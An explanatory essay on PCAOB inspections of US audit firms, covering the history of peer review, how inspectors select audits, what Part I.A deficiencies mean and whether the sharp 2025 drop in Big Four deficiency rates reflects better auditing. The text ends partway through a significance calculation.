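# PCAOB inspections and the evidence on whether inspecting auditors raises audit quality

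## Why auditors are inspected, and how researchers judge the result

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees the accounting firms auditing US public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and gave it the power to inspect those firms. Its inspectors read the files of finished audits and judge whether the auditors did enough work to support the opinions they signed. In 2024 they reviewed parts of 803 audits at 171 firms, according to *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member. The speaker says that audit quality has improved dramatically in twenty years and that inspections were a defining factor. Researchers have been trying to find out whether that is true for most of those twenty years.

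Whether inspections raise audit quality also matters to people outside accounting. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. Its *Financial Assurance* (2024) lists oversight boards for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, among the ideas drawn from the replies.

### What an auditor promises

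An issuer is a company that has registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Every year it must publish financial statements and have an independent accounting firm audit them. The firm ends each engagement (one audit of one client for one year) by giving its opinion on whether the statements are fair. For larger issuers, it gives a separate opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the company's procedures for keeping its accounts accurate.

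An audit opinion covers less than many readers suppose. Auditing standards, as Christensen and colleagues (2016) summarise them, require the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if large enough to matter to an investor. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, and the standards do not set a number for it. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports a common rule of thumb that an auditor may accept a five percent risk of approving materially wrong accounts. The auditor gives no view on whether the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

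Before 2002, a company's managers generally chose its auditor and approved the fee. Congress then gave that job to the audit committee, a group drawn from the company's board of directors, but the company still pays for the audit. The investors who rely on the auditor's opinion never see the work behind it.

Economists call such a service a credence good. The expert who sells it decides how much of it the buyer needs, and the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the work was necessary or well done. Aobdia compares the auditor to a doctor who performs needless procedures or a mechanic who orders needless repairs. An auditor on a fixed fee may also be tempted to do too little, since each hour of work reduces the profit.

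Even in hindsight, shareholders have trouble telling a good audit from a bad one. Suppose 4 in every 100 companies would publish materially wrong accounts if nobody checked them. An auditor who signed clean opinions on all 100 without doing any work would be right 96 times, and a shareholder in one of those 96 companies could not tell this auditor from a diligent one. The four failures are also weak evidence, because the auditor can reply that reasonable assurance leaves room for misses and that the managers lied. Most of the evidence of how well the auditor did the work is in its working papers, and the case for inspection is that someone competent, with no stake in the result, should read them.

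### Firms reviewing one another

Until 2002 the profession did that reading itself, under an arrangement that grew out of an earlier run of scandals. In December 1976 the staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management reported that the eight largest accounting firms audited 85 percent of the companies on the New York and American stock exchanges (*Summary of The Accounting Establishment*, 1976). The staff thought these firms were more concerned with the managers who selected them than with the public. The subcommittee's own report, *Improving the Accountability of Publicly Owned Corporations and Their Auditors* (1977), is usually called the Metcalf report after the subcommittee's chairman. According to the PCAOB speech, it recommended an independent body to set standards, review audits and publish firms' failings. The profession opposed the proposal, and it lapsed.

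Peer review emerged instead. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association, set up a section for firms with SEC clients and required the section's members to undergo review by other accountants. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the members' dues, monitored the programme.

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, give the best picture of how peer review worked. Every three years, reviewers interviewed a firm's staff, read a sample of its working papers and issued one opinion on the whole firm's quality control. The opinion was graded on a four-level scale from clean to adverse, and the AICPA made it public. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews Hilary and Lennox collected, the reviewer was a single other firm, which the reviewed firm could choose. The AICPA forbade two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary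 and Lennox found no breaches.

Critics doubted that reviewers could find problems or wanted to. Reviewers looked at procedures and paperwork without directly testing whether the audit work was right, so a firm could prepare by tidying its files and coaching its staff. A former SEC chairman told the Senate in 2002 that the process was "too incestuous". *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, relays an expert panel's finding that the quality-control standards were so general that firms with weak practices could still pass. The AICPA had rejected the panel's advice that reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board, rather than the firm under review, as their client. The board's new charter capped its budget at $5.2 million. The board said the idea for the cap came from the AICPA and one or more of the largest firms. Nobody in the system could issue a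 subpoena, and the AICPA's ethics investigators generally waited two or three years for lawsuits to finish before starting on a case.

The Enron scandal did more than any statistic to end peer review. Deloitte had reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2001, in what Andersen called "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history" (CNN, 2002). Andersen passed, according to *KPMG Caught Out by US Watchdog*, an opinion piece from CMA Australia.

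The statistical evidence on peer review is more favorable. Hilary and Lennox counted the SEC clients that firms gained and lost in the year after a review. Firms with clean opinions gained 3.5 percent on net, and firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8 percent. No such pattern appeared in the year before the opinion. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have observed themselves but not to those they could, which suggests that the opinions gave them new information. Lennox and Pittman (2010) report that the PCAOB itself used old peer review reports to identify weaker firms for its first inspections.

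None of this proves that peer review made audits better, and such data would not show the faults that reviewers missed. But inspection replaced a system that produced some usable information, so a fair test would compare it with that system. Comparing it with no oversight at all would overstate the benefit of inspection.

### What Congress created

Reform nearly stalled because, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, the Senate leadership had no floor time for the bill until September 2002. On June 25, the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed its bill 97–0 in July, and President Bush signed the final version into law on July 30.

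Under the law, U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), the PCAOB has four main functions:

- It registers the accounting firms that audit issuers and broker-dealers.
- It sets standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence.
- It inspects registered firms.
- It investigates and disciplines firms and the people who work in them.

Registration gives the other three their force because no firm may lawfully audit an issuer without it, and the PCAOB can revoke it. That is why the Senate Banking Committee's report on the *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) called registration the "linchpin" of the board's authority. The AICPA, by contrast, could at most expel a member from the association.

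Congress also tried to keep the board independent of the accounting profession. Exactly two of its five full-time members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, and none may take money from an accounting firm apart from a fixed pension. Fees on issuers and broker-dealers fund most of the board's budget, and the SEC appoints the members and approves the budget and rules.

The Senate Banking Committee wanted inspectors to catch problems in a firm's procedures, training and "culture" before they led to failed audits and large losses for investors. Such prevention is hard to measure. Much of the peer reviewers' method survived. Hilary and Lennox point out that PCAOB inspectors also interview staff and read documentation, and that firms know in advance that they are coming. The larger change was in who inspects the firms and how they can act on their findings.

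### Measuring something nobody can see

Researchers need a measure of audit quality to test whether inspection works, but there is no agreed definition. Doxey and colleagues favour accuracy: an audit is good if the accounts the auditor approved turn out to be right. On that definition, they conclude that audits of public companies are better than most people think. Regulators have called the definition simplistic. The auditor who signed 100 opinions unread would pass, because four errors in a hundred is below the five percent rule of thumb. The alternative is to judge whether the evidence supported the opinion on the day the auditor signed, whatever came out later. PCAOB inspectors do this, but using their verdicts to show that their inspections work would be circular.

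Most studies therefore fall back on audit-quality proxies, observable quantities that ought to move with audit quality. Four of them recur throughout the research.

| Proxy | What it is | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | A company withdraws accounts it has published and corrects them. | Somebody has to find the error first, so closer scrutiny can raise the count while audits are improving. |
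| Abnormal accruals | Accruals are the part of profit that has not arrived as cash. The abnormal part is what a statistical model cannot explain from things like sales and assets, and a large value may mean that managers stretched their estimates. | A company that is growing fast or has an unusual business can score badly with perfectly honest accounts. |
| Going-concern opinions | The auditor warns that the client may not survive the next year. | An auditor who fears blame can warn too readily, so more warnings need not mean better judgment. |
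| Reported control weaknesses | The company or its auditor discloses a serious flaw in the company's ICFR. | A low count fits sound controls, and it fits an auditor who did not look. |

A result that appears in several of these measures is more credible than a result that appears in only one, because the measures can be wrong for different reasons.

Even a perfect measure of audit quality would not show whether inspections had improved it. Audits may have improved after 2002 because of inspections, or because the Enron scandal had made everyone more cautious. The standard way to address this problem is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group.

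Take some invented numbers. Before inspections begin, 10 percent of the clients of soon-to-be-inspected firms restate their accounts, against 8 percent of the clients of firms that inspectors will not visit. Afterwards the figures are 6 percent and 7 percent. Looking only at the inspected firms, one would credit inspection with a fall of 4 percentage points. But restatements fell by 1 point where there were no inspections, so the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

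(6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3 percentage points.

The calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without inspections. That assumption can easily fail. If inspectors go first to firms that have just had an unusually bad year, those firms will probably look better the next year whatever the inspectors do. This is a concern for PCAOB inspections because Lennox and Pittman found that the PCAOB aimed its first round at weaker firms.

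Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) take a careful approach in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. They test whether share prices respond more strongly to earnings news once inspections have begun, as they should if investors trust the numbers more. For the large audit firms, which the PCAOB began inspecting at nearly the same time, the comparison group is foreign companies listed in the United States whose non-US auditors the first inspections did not reach. The PCAOB took three years to inspect all the small firms, so the study compares firms inspected early with firms still waiting. This second comparison is cleaner because it overlaps very little with the dates on which other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. The researchers concede that finding no effect would have proved little, since audits might have improved without investors noticing.

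### The claim as a chain of premises

"Inspection makes audits better" is really several claims, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

1. **Inspectors look at the right audits.** They open only some of a firm's files, and read only parts of those. If they choose badly, the worst work goes unread.
2. **They find real faults.** A finding has to reflect work that left the accounts at risk, and not merely a thin file or a difference of professional opinion.
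3. **Their findings cause changes that spread.** Better work on the 803 audits that inspectors looked at in 2024 would do nothing for investors in the other companies unless firms changed how they audit everyone.
4. **The changes are of substance.** Auditors can also respond by writing more down for the inspector's benefit, at the client's expense, while the accounts get no more reliable.
5. **Outsiders can learn of the faults.** Clients left firms with bad peer reviews, and they can punish weak auditors again only if they can tell which ones are weak. Inspection could still work by direct pressure on the firms if this premise failed, but it would lose the help of the market.
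6. **The regulator stays willing to act.** A firm that expects no consequences has little reason to change, and the PCAOB's budget and membership are in the hands of the SEC.

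## How audits are chosen and examined

The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* set out how inspectors choose and examine audits. Inspectors do not try to find every fault in the audits they review.

### Which firms, and when

The PCAOB inspects annual firms, which regularly audit more than 100 issuers, every year. It inspects triennial firms, which audit 100 or fewer, at least once every three calendar years, with a few exceptions.

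PCAOB inspectors examine an audit after the auditor has signed the audit report. In a sample timetable that PCAOB staff drew up in 2026, inspectors examine audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, and the public part of the inspection report comes out around the end of June 2026. By then investors have been relying on those accounts for more than a year.

The three-year cycle can also leave some audits unexamined, because inspectors generally choose those a firm has finished most recently. They go further back only in special cases, such as when a firm has no recent audits. If they visit a small firm in 2023 and return in 2026, they will mostly read audits from the past year or so, and much of the work the firm did between visits will probably never be inspected. The firm cannot count on a three-year interval, though, because that is the maximum and the PCAOB may come sooner.

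### Choosing audits, and parts of audits

The inspection team chooses some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in the selection. For 2025, the PCAOB told firms that its staff would favour audits of companies in industries with specialised accounting or exposure to economic and political turmoil. Staff would also favour audits in sectors where inspectors had previously found more deficiencies, and audits of companies at higher risk of failing.

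A firm that could predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect could assign its best people to those audits and put less effort into the rest. The PCAOB therefore included some unpredictable selections in its 2025 plan. In 2019, the SEC found that KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had used leaked PCAOB lists of upcoming inspections to revise audit files before inspectors read them.

The team then chooses focus areas within each audit. It favours areas that are complex, that matter most to the accounts, that carry a higher risk of material misstatement, or where auditors keep making mistakes. It may also look at matters outside the accounts, such as the auditor's independence from the client. An inspector might spend days reviewing how the auditor tested a company's revenue without looking at the audit papers on its payroll.

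### From the work papers to the comment form

For each focus area, inspectors read the work papers and interview the people who did the work. In a hypothetical case, a bank expects 2 percent of its loans to go bad and has set aside money to cover them. The auditor's file contains the bank's calculation and a note that 2 percent seemed reasonable, but nothing to suggest that anyone compared the figure with the bank's past losses.

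When inspectors see a possible deficiency, they first discuss it with the firm. The firm may resolve the matter by pointing to work elsewhere in the audit file, such as a spreadsheet. If the inspectors still see a deficiency, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then considers any reply and decides whether to include the matter in the inspection report and, if so, in which category.

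The firm can do the missing work before the report appears, so a published finding may describe a problem it has already fixed. If the work turns up an error, the firm may tell the bank's managers that the accounts need changing and take steps to stop investors relying on its old opinion. Inspectors sometimes check a sample of these repairs.

In serious cases the inspection team can refer the matter to the PCAOB's Division of Enforcement and Investigations, to the SEC, or to other federal, state or foreign authorities. The PCAOB treats a finding in a report as information from the inspection team, not a ruling on whether the firm did anything punishable. According to the PCAOB staff's timetable, a firm that disputes certain findings in the final report has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.

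This exchange should remove some mistaken findings, since the auditors know the file better than the inspectors do. It may also favour firms that are good at arguing. The published findings are those that remain after the firm has had a chance to object.

### What inspectors cannot see

Inspectors can review the auditor's files and what the client has published, but they have no direct access to the client's managers or its books and records.

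In the bank example, an inspector can establish that the file contains no test of the 2 percent figure, but cannot pull the loan records to find out whether the figure was right. This is why the PCAOB says it often cannot tell whether a deficient audit left the accounts materially wrong. A more worrying possibility is that the bank's managers forged the loan records and the auditor carefully checked the forgeries, in which case the file might look excellent.

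PCAOB staff also talk to some people on the client's side. In 2024 they held 272 interviews with audit committee chairs. The PCAOB uses these interviews to plan inspections and says they cover topics such as relations with the audit firm and the economic climate. Inspectors would learn far more from the company's ledgers, but examining those would come close to auditing the company a second time.

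### The chance of facing an inspection

In a hypothetical case, a firm audits 1,000 issuers and the PCAOB inspects 64 of those audits each year. If the PCAOB picks them at random, each audit has a 6.4 percent chance of being inspected in a given year.

The partner in charge of an audit usually has more than one client. For a partner with four, the chance that inspectors pick at least one in a given year is one minus the chance that they miss all four:

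1 − (1 − 0.064)^4 = 1 − 0.936^4 ≈ 23 percent.

Over five years the partner signs 20 audits. If each year's draw is independent of the last, the chance becomes

1 − 0.936^20 ≈ 73 percent.

Even if the PCAOB inspects only 6 percent of a firm's audits each year, a partner with four audit clients will more likely than not have at least one audit inspected within five years. The partner does not know which client it will be, and so has a reason to take care over all four.

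Inspectors are much less likely to read any particular area of an audit than to select the audit. If each audit has ten areas and inspectors read three of them at random, the yearly chance that they read a given area is 6.4 percent × 0.3, or about 2 percent.

Risk-based selection changes these odds greatly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 audits look risky, and the inspectors take 48 of their 64 from that group and 16 from the 800 that look ordinary.

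| Illustrative chance of inspection | All 64 at random | Risk-based: risky audits | Risk-based: ordinary audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, one year | 6.4% | 24% | 2% |
| Partner with four such audits, one year | 23% | 67% | 8% |
| The same partner, five years | 73% | 99.6% | 33% |

A partner whose clients all look risky is now almost certain to face an inspection within five years, while a partner with four ordinary clients has a one-in-three chance. If auditors are careful because they fear inspection, risk-based selection puts more of that pressure on risky audits and less on ordinary ones. This is worthwhile when inspectors can tell which audits are risky. The 16 ordinary audits selected also affect more than those 16, because without them a partner with only ordinary clients would have no inspection to fear.

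Selection in one year can affect a client's odds of selection in the next, because inspectors may return to clients whose audits they have reviewed before and check whether the work has improved.

### Finding faults and measuring quality

Risk-based selection is better at finding bad audits, and random selection is better at showing how good a firm's audits are on average. Suppose a firm does 200 risky audits and 800 ordinary ones, that 30 percent of the risky audits and 5 percent of the ordinary ones contain a serious fault, and that inspectors always spot it. The firm then has 60 faulty risky audits and 40 faulty ordinary ones, which together are 10 percent of its work. Inspectors who chose only risky audits would find faults in about 30 percent of them, compared with about 10 percent in a random sample of all the firm's audits.

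Inspectors would find about 6 faulty audits in a random sample of 64, and about 15 in the risk-based sample (30 percent of 48 plus 5 percent of 16). The risk-based sample is therefore a better use of their time for an investor in one of those companies, or for a regulator who wants the faults fixed.

The inspected audits had a fault rate of about 23 percent (15 of 64), more than twice the firm's true rate of 10 percent, so the inspection result is not a reliable measure of the whole firm. If inspectors drew at random within each group, a statistician could correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the firm's audits: (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 5) = 10 percent. But inspectors use judgment in picking risky audits, so nobody knows exactly how likely each audit was to be selected.

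Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose that in the following year the inspectors split their 64 reviews evenly, 32 and 32. They would find about 11 faulty audits, and the rate would drop from 24 percent to 17.5 percent although no auditor had changed anything. A deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion. In August 2026 the Center for Audit Quality, an audit-industry body, took continued falls in deficiency rates as a sign of "meaningful progress". The progress may well be real, but a falling rate is weak evidence of it unless the mix of inspected audits stayed much the same. The center's own *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) warns against treating the findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm, and the PCAOB says its reports are not meant as a "balanced report card".

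Random samples can give imprecise estimates. If 10 percent of a large firm's 1,000 audits are faulty, a random sample of 64 would usually contain between 2 and 11 faulty audits, so the estimated fault rate could be anywhere from 3 to 17 percent. The sample would also miss about 94 of the firm's 100 faulty audits. At a small firm where inspectors read three audits, a random sample would provide almost no information about the firm's overall fault rate.

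### A proposal to tie the number of reviews to a firm's risk

The PCAOB is reconsidering how it selects audits. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, called the overhaul of inspections "our No. 1 priority" in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients and risky parts of the accounts, and said the PCAOB might inspect more audits.

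In May the PCAOB set up the Inspections Modernization Council, a panel of outsiders, to advise on the changes. It has up to 12 unpaid members, who speak for themselves, not their employers (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*, 2026). The Council met in July and August, and the PCAOB (2026) then published some of its staff's discussion material.

In the staff's model, inspectors would first rate the risk of the firm as a whole. PCAOB staff listed more than twenty possible factors, among them the firm's record of client restatements, staff turnover, private equity ownership, past inspection results and reports by short sellers, who bet on share prices falling. The rating would then set how many engagements inspectors review:

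| | Firm with lower risks | Firm with higher risks |
|---|---|---|
| Annual firms | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
| Triennial firms | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |

Inspectors would add audits they considered risky, and others to test the firm's most important quality controls. The staff gave no number for these additions, so it is unclear from the model whether total coverage would rise or fall. Before any additions, if inspectors reviewed ten of the hypothetical firm's 1,000 audits each year, the partner with four clients would have about a 4 percent chance of having at least one audit reviewed that year. With sixty reviews, the chance would be about 22 percent.

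It is also unclear how inspectors would pick the basic 10 to 60 reviews. The staff called them "random, traditional" but also asked the Council whether selection should be mainly random, mainly risk-based or a combination. If the PCAOB added targeted reviews to a random core and reported the two sets of results separately, it could use the core to estimate the firm's average quality and the additions to look for faults.

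Even so, the estimate would be least reliable at the firms with the best ratings, where the sample would be smallest. If 10 percent of a large firm's audits are faulty, a random sample of ten will include no faulty audits about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a sample of 25. A firm that the PCAOB had wrongly rated as low-risk could keep that rating for years by chance.

Using firms' own assessments raises a different problem, because a firm that looked hard for its own faults might attract more inspectors than one that barely looked. At present a firm cannot influence which audits the inspectors choose, but under the model the results of its internal monitoring would feed into its risk rating. The staff's list also includes evidence that the firm does not control, such as enforcement cases and the SEC's comment letters to companies. The effect would depend heavily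 on how much weight inspectors gave that evidence, which the staff left open.

Staff also asked the Council whether every firm should have a minimum number of reviews, and whether different numbers at the four largest firms would cause concern. Those firms have had similar numbers in the past, and the inspection reports disclose them. If one firm's number jumped from 20 to 50, investors might take the increase as a judgment of the firm's quality, even though it would have been set before inspectors reviewed any of those audits.

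Technology might eventually ease the shortage of inspectors. Staff planned to pilot AI assistants in June 2026 to help with comment forms, and one of their longer-term ideas is an AI-assisted first pass through an inspection, with people following up. If this first pass could reliably cover every audit, the choice between random and risk-based samples would matter much less, but the staff's model is still based on samples.

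The board let the staff publish this material without approving any of it. It has since moved ahead with QC 1000, the quality-control standard that Logothetis wants as the foundation of the new inspections, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The board adopted amendments to the standard in September 2026, and the SEC gave final approval in early November for it to take effect on December 15, CPA Practice Advisor reports. On November 19 the board approved its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. The PCAOB's July announcement of the draft plan listed modernising inspections as one of six goals. The PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates*, which run to November 19, include no decision to adopt the staff's selection model.

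## What a reported deficiency means

When the PCAOB publishes an inspection report, it sorts the faults it found in individual audits into three categories. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), on the Big Four firm known as EY, defines them as follows:

- Part I.A covers deficiencies so significant that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. That may be the opinion on the accounts, the opinion on ICFR, or both.
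- Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards and rules, which did not leave an opinion short of evidence. EY's included lapses in keeping audit documents and in communicating with audit committees.
- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules, such as certain financial ties to a client. The PCAOB says that such a breach does not necessarily mean the firm had stopped being impartial.

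Criticisms of the firm's quality control go into Part II, which the PCAOB at first keeps secret.

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency, however many each audit has. An audit with one weak test of a seemingly minor control therefore adds as much to the rate as an audit with a dozen deficiencies. In EY's 2024 inspection, 18 audits had Part I.A deficiencies, but inspectors cited the standard on auditing internal control over financial reporting 54 times.

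### Unsupported opinions, wrong opinions and misstated accounts

One of EY's three Part I.A audits in 2025 involved income tax. The client treated some of its foreign subsidiaries' profits as permanently reinvested abroad. Under US accounting rules, a company that intends to leave such profits abroad need not record the further tax it would owe if it brought them home. Inspectors found that EY had not sufficiently tested the deferred tax on these profits, or the client's controls over it.

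The right tax figure depends on what the company intends, so an auditor would normally want to see evidence such as cash forecasts or dividend plans. If EY had gone back and found solid plans to spend the money abroad, its opinion would have been right, even though EY lacked the evidence for it when it signed. If EY had instead found a plan to bring a large dividend home, the recorded tax would have been too low. If that error was material, the accounts were misstated and the opinion on them was wrong. The PCAOB lists no restatement or revised opinion from EY's 2025 inspection, so an outsider knows only that the opinion was unsupported.

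Accounts can also be misstated after a sound audit, as with the bank's forged loan records. An auditor can be wrong about ICFR even when the accounts are right, because a weak control may not yet have allowed an error into them.

PCAOB staff regard an unsupported opinion as more than a technicality. In their *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), they write that investors could not rely on such an opinion for reasonable assurance when the company filed it, even if later work confirms it. They compare the auditor's work with the examination the auditor promised.

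Inspection reports put an audit in a separate "incorrect opinion" class only if the inspection led the company to restate its accounts, or led the firm to withdraw or revise its opinion on ICFR. According to the EY report and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026), the two firms together had 96 audits with Part I.A deficiencies in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections. In eight of them, the inspection led the firm to change an opinion, and in three of those eight the company also restated its accounts.

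The Center for Audit Quality points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. BDO performed that audit. It is fairer to count only the 39 audits with Part I.A deficiencies, but one in 39 is still rare. An 8 percent deficiency rate therefore does not mean that 8 percent of the accounts were wrong.

Inspectors check only a sample of the firms' follow-up work, so some of the other 38 sets of accounts may also have been wrong. The number of restatements is therefore a minimum count of the accounts that contained errors.

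### How a firm can contest a finding

A firm that has unsuccessfully disputed a comment form can still challenge any finding before the board, within 30 days of receiving a draft of the inspection report from the PCAOB. The board can change the report as it sees fit. It then publishes the firm's response as an appendix, leaving out anything it has agreed to keep confidential. These responses are usually bland. In its 2026 response, BDO said that it had evaluated the matters and taken appropriate action.

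After the board issues the final report, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review under the SEC's Rule 140. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, explains the procedure in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC can decline the request. If it accepts, it considers only whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which regulators seldom lose. During the review, the PCAOB normally publishes the report with the disputed findings blacked out, so an attentive reader can tell that the firm has appealed.

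Audit firms may be growing more willing to challenge findings. Kramer quotes a July 2026 memo in which the law firm King & Spalding told readers there had never been a better time to do so.

Only the firm can appeal, and it has no reason to ask for more findings. An investor cannot ask the SEC to restore a finding that the board removed. Successful challenges therefore lower the published deficiency rate, whether or not the original finding was sound. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, because the law keeps drafts, comment forms and appeals confidential.

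### The rates since 2020

The Big Four's combined Part I.A deficiency rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, then fell below its 2020 level. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives the figures for 2020 to 2024, and the PCAOB published the 2025 results in August 2026.

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
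|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four deficiency rate | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports each firm's results. The next table combines its figures with those in the inspection reports. Each cell gives the number of audits with Part I.A deficiencies, the number inspected and the deficiency rate.

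| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

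Smaller firms do worse, though most groups of them also improved. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, from an October 2026 staff report. "Network" firms, like the six firms above, belong to a global accounting network, and "independent" firms do not.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US independent firms, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
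| US independent firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US network firms | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US independent firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The PCAOB mostly inspects different small firms each year, so part of the change in their rates reflects who was due for a visit.

### The 2025 fall

In the September 2026 post, Kramer calls the Big Four's improvement "astonishing" and doubts that better auditing explains all of it. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent, depending on the starting year. Progress also sped up as the rate neared zero, when one would expect it to slow. All four firms improved sharply in the same year. The SEC had also replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget.

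The size of the improvement depends a good deal on the starting year. Kramer's trend lines begin in 2022 or 2023, when the deficiency rate was at its peak. In 2020 the rate was 12 percent, and Deloitte's was 4 percent, lower than in 2025. The combined rate of 8 percent is the lowest in these six years, but the firms had come fairly close to it before.

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but PCAOB staff have also reported changes in how the large firms work. The staff attributed the more modest improvement of 2024 to more time working together on site, more training for junior auditors, larger central teams devoted to audit quality and closer supervision. If such measures take a year or two to work, one would expect some further improvement in 2025.

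The EY report gives little sign that the PCAOB instead picked easier audits. In both 2024 and 2025, inspectors chose 48 of EY's audits by risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other 4. Inspectors found revenue deficiencies in 9 of the 44 audits where they reviewed revenue in 2024, and in 1 of 42 in 2025. For inventory, deficient audits fell from 3 of 19 to none of 20. BDO's mix of selections also hardly changed. The kinds of clients that inspectors considered risky could still have changed, since the number of risk-based selections doesn't show how hard those audits were.

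The randomly chosen audits would be the best check, because the PCAOB's view of risk does not affect which ones are picked. But there are too few of them to support a conclusion. At most one of EY's 12 was deficient in 2024, and none was in 2025.

Inspectors might also have become more lenient. A Part I.A finding depends on a judgment that the missing evidence was significant enough to undermine the opinion, and an inspector who applies a slightly higher threshold will report fewer findings. Discussion slides that PCAOB staff prepared in 2026 mention findings about audit evidence that are "significant but not an audit failure" and do not currently appear in inspection reports. Nobody outside the PCAOB knows whether the number of such findings grew in 2025.

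Kramer mainly suspects that the firms persuaded the board to remove findings. In 2025, all four reports were dated February 26. In 2026, the Deloitte and KPMG reports were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, and the PCAOB published none of them until August 13. Kramer thinks challenges to the draft reports could explain the gaps. An SEC review seems less likely, because no report with blacked-out findings appeared on the PCAOB's website. Kramer admits to "piling one speculation on top of another", but considers a huge simultaneous improvement at four firms even more speculative.

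The timing of an earlier forecast counts against this explanation, at least for EY. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reports that on October 1, 2025, EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10 percent, or at most 6 of 64 audits. The forecast came more than nine months before the date on EY's inspection report and four months before the PCAOB's new chair took office. EY ended up with 3 deficient audits. Unless EY was already counting on winning its challenges, later removals explain at most about 3 of the 15-audit drop.

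Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms This Year* (2026) points out that the new board members arrived after the 2025 inspections. That is a good answer to the charge that they told inspectors to be lenient, but a weaker one to Kramer's suspicion that the board acted on the drafts, because the new members were in office when the board approved the final reports.

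The deficiency rate fell by 34 percentage points at the annually inspected independent firms, against 12 at the Big Four. The independent firms have much less influence in Washington, so a general softening of standards would fit this pattern better than favouritism towards the largest and most politically influential firms, which is Kramer's worry. Softer standards would fit less well with the non-US network firms, whose rate rose slightly, although the PCAOB inspects different firms in that group each year.

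The PCAOB has not offered its own explanation. Jha quotes its chair, Logothetis, as saying in October that it was "working to identify the factors that produced these results". The Center for Audit Quality credited the firms with progress on August 20, before Kramer's post appeared.

Audits at the large firms probably improved. The deficiency rate was already falling in 2024, before the political changes, and the firms had made changes that could plausibly have helped. It is still unknown how much of the 12-point drop came from better work and how much from a higher bar for findings.

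### What a significance test can show

Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 50 of 255 Big Four audits in 2024 (19.6 percent) and in 20 of 256 in 2025 (7.8 percent), or 70 of 511 (13.7 percent) over the two years. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains this fall at 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 6,000 for EY alone. Anyone can check these odds from the published counts.

Assume that the underlying rate was 13.7 percent in both years and that the audits are independent of one another. The difference between two samples of this size would then have a standard error of

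√[0.137 × 0.863 × (1/255 + 1/256)] ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points.

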